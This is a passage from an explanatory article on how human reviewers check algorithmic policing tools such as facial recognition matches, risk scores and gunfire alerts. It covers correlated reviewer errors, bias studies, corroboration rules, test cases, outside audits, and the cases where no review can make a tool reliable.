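Real reviewers usually fall somewhere in between. Statisticians measure how far their mistakes coincide with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share of false matches that both reviewers miss is:

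0.3² + *r* × 0.3 × 0.7

At a correlation of 0.5, the two reviewers together miss about 20%, more than twice as many as independent reviewers would. Adding a second reviewer, even an independent one, also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, and police act only when both approve, they lose 19% of the correct matches.

In the Mayfield case, two colleagues confirmed the first FBI examiner's match, and a court-appointed expert later agreed. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) tested how knowledge of an earlier verdict affects a later one. Its 195 participants watched short videos and then decided whether a face belonged to the person they had just seen. For some videos, they also learned what someone with exceptional face-recognition ability had supposedly decided.

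| What participants learned about the earlier verdict | Correct answers out of 6, different person | Correct answers out of 6, same person |
|---|---|---|
| "Match" | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| "No match" | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Nothing | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Participants tended to follow the earlier verdict, and those with a better memory for faces were no less affected. The clearest harm came from false "no match" verdicts, which led people to miss somebody they should have recognised. Participants were slightly less accurate after a false "match" than with no information, but that difference could have been due to chance. They were also laypeople relying on memory, not examiners comparing two photographs.

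A force can hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, but if she receives only the matches he approved, she can easily guess what he decided. The force should therefore also send her some that he rejected. Curley and colleagues cite earlier research in which pairs matched faces better than individuals did, which suggests that reviewers may benefit from discussing a match after each has recorded an answer.

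### Requiring other evidence before an arrest

Detroit's settlement and Maryland's law require evidence beyond a facial recognition match before an arrest. No published trial seems to have measured how many mistakes such a rule prevents, so the case for it is based on past wrongful arrests and on arithmetic.

In the 10,000-person example, an independent inquiry into all 575 people left 48 offenders and about 15 harmless people under suspicion, a precision of 76%. The police could instead have the better reviewer read the files first, then inquire only into the 270 people still under suspicion. If mistakes in the two steps were unrelated, about 43 offenders and six harmless people would be left, and precision would rise to 88%. The file review would also spare 297 harmless people an inquiry that might involve questioning their neighbours or employers.

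The drawback is that 37 of the 80 flagged offenders would no longer be under suspicion. Police can reduce this problem by continuing to investigate, because the rule prevents an arrest but not further inquiries. Waiting is harder to defend when somebody is in immediate danger. A woman who reports a violent partner needs protection before officers have finished collecting evidence, but a force can often protect her without arresting anyone based on a score.

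### Written reasons for agreement too

Requiring reasons only for overrides, as Kentucky did, makes agreement the easier choice, a risk Sterz and colleagues also point out. Requiring reasons for both agreement and overrides removes that advantage.

Some evidence suggests that accountability can reduce automation bias. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people in a simulated cockpit made fewer automation-bias errors if they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. A review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) found that accountability encourages careful thought only under certain conditions, such as when people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves and don't know what answer their audience wants. The second condition isn't met when officers explain their decisions in writing to a sergeant they know wants arrests.

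Neither work shows that a form improves police decisions, and officers can fill in forms with stock phrases such as "I have considered all the circumstances," which would fit all 575 files. A more useful form would require the officer to record what she checked besides the score, where she found it, and what would have changed her mind. At five minutes a file, this would add about 48 hours. Supervisors would also have to read some of the answers, since software could easily write plausible ones for every file.

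### Test cases with known answers

A force can't work out the shares of true and false flags that a reviewer clears, *w* and *c*, from ordinary records, because nobody knows which of the 575 people are harmless. It can estimate them by adding test cases to a reviewer's normal work without telling her which they are. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest including people who look like the offender but can't have committed the crime, perhaps because they were already dead.

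Other fields already use tests like this. Software at many airports inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether she missed one. The Houston Forensic Science Center has put mock cases into its examiners' work since 2015.

Test cases may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a target. They missed about 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. An officer checking alerts from a system like the Metropolitan Police's, where about one in 208 is false, may have a similar problem. False test alerts would make errors less rare, but the force would have to cancel each one before anyone stopped a passer-by.

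Testing a reviewer on a few files gives only a rough estimate of how often she catches false flags. If she catches six out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. If she catches 30 out of 50, the range narrows to between 46% and 72%, but reviewing 50 files at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours. The test files must also look real, because a reviewer who recognises a test will take more care than usual. Closed cases with well-established outcomes are a good source, though they may be easier than disputed cases.

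### Outside audit

A force that designs and marks its own tests has an interest in good results. The legal scholar Johann Laux argues for applying "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory, to the people who oversee AI. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that officials may fail, which is why they have elections, juries and independent courts. Under Laux's proposal, authorities would have to justify their oversight arrangements, preferably with evidence that reviewers perform well, and publish how those arrangements work. People affected by the decisions could challenge them, and auditors would rotate so that they didn't become too close to the organisations they inspect.

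These measures can conflict. An auditor who moves on after two years may leave just after learning how a force's software works. Laux also notes that requiring two people to make a decision may guard against bad motives, but that two are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgements. A third reviewer could break a tie, though reviewing the 575 flags would then take 575 hours.

An outside auditor can find patterns that reviewers miss because they see one case at a time. In 2021 Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts from ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire. Each alert had already passed a human check, because company employees listen to the recordings before police receive an alert. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after only about 9% of the alerts, or 11% of those with a recorded outcome. The other alerts weren't necessarily false,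 because a gunman may leave no evidence. The inspector general also found that some officers had used the frequency of alerts in an area to help justify stopping people there.

An audit usually comes after the harm. The auditor needs the logs, the test results and a sample of the people the system didn't flag, but a vendor may claim that some of this is a trade secret. A police force can most easily secure access before it buys the software, by making it a condition of the contract.

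### When no review can rescue a tool

Review cannot make some tools reliable, because the offence they predict is too rare. Suppose only one of the 10,000 people assessed will commit the offence, and the system's error rates stay the same. It will flag about 500 harmless people and probably the offender too. The better reviewer would need about 167 hours to reduce the 500 to 200. If officers then investigated those 200, about six harmless people would remain under suspicion, and the chance that the offender also remained under suspicion would be less than even.

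Place-based crime forecasts can be wrong so often that a commander who reviews every one will find few that are useful. In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that Geolitica had made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to police. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the software.

Review also fails if the reviewer can't discover the mistake, as when a tool gives the wrong weight to seasonal work. Officers can't find such a fault if their force keeps the tool's workings secret from them. If the tool learned from the force's own patrol records, even the answers to the test cases may be wrong.

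Some mistakes cause harm before a reviewer can act. If an alert about a gun sends armed officers to a school within minutes, a careful reviewer who cancels it after half an hour is too late. To prevent that harm, the police force would have to change how officers respond to unverified alerts or stop using the alerts.

Other mistakes never reach a reviewer. Someone looking for the 20 offenders the system missed would have to read about 471 unflagged files, or 157 hours' work, to find each one, on average. If software selected which women's reports of violence officers read, even perfect review of those reports wouldn't help the women whose reports were left out. To help them, the force would need a different tool or enough staff to read every report.

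Finally, even an accurate forecast may not justify the action the police want to take. If the law or basic fairness requires evidence that Marc is planning to flee or offend, a reviewer cannot get that evidence by checking his 22% risk.

A force often can't know in advance whether review can make a tool acceptable, but it can find out by testing its reviewers on old cases before it acts on any flags. If they clear true and false flags at the same rate, their multiplier is 1, meaning that review doesn't change the share of remaining flags that are true. The force should then ask whether it would use the tool without a reviewer.
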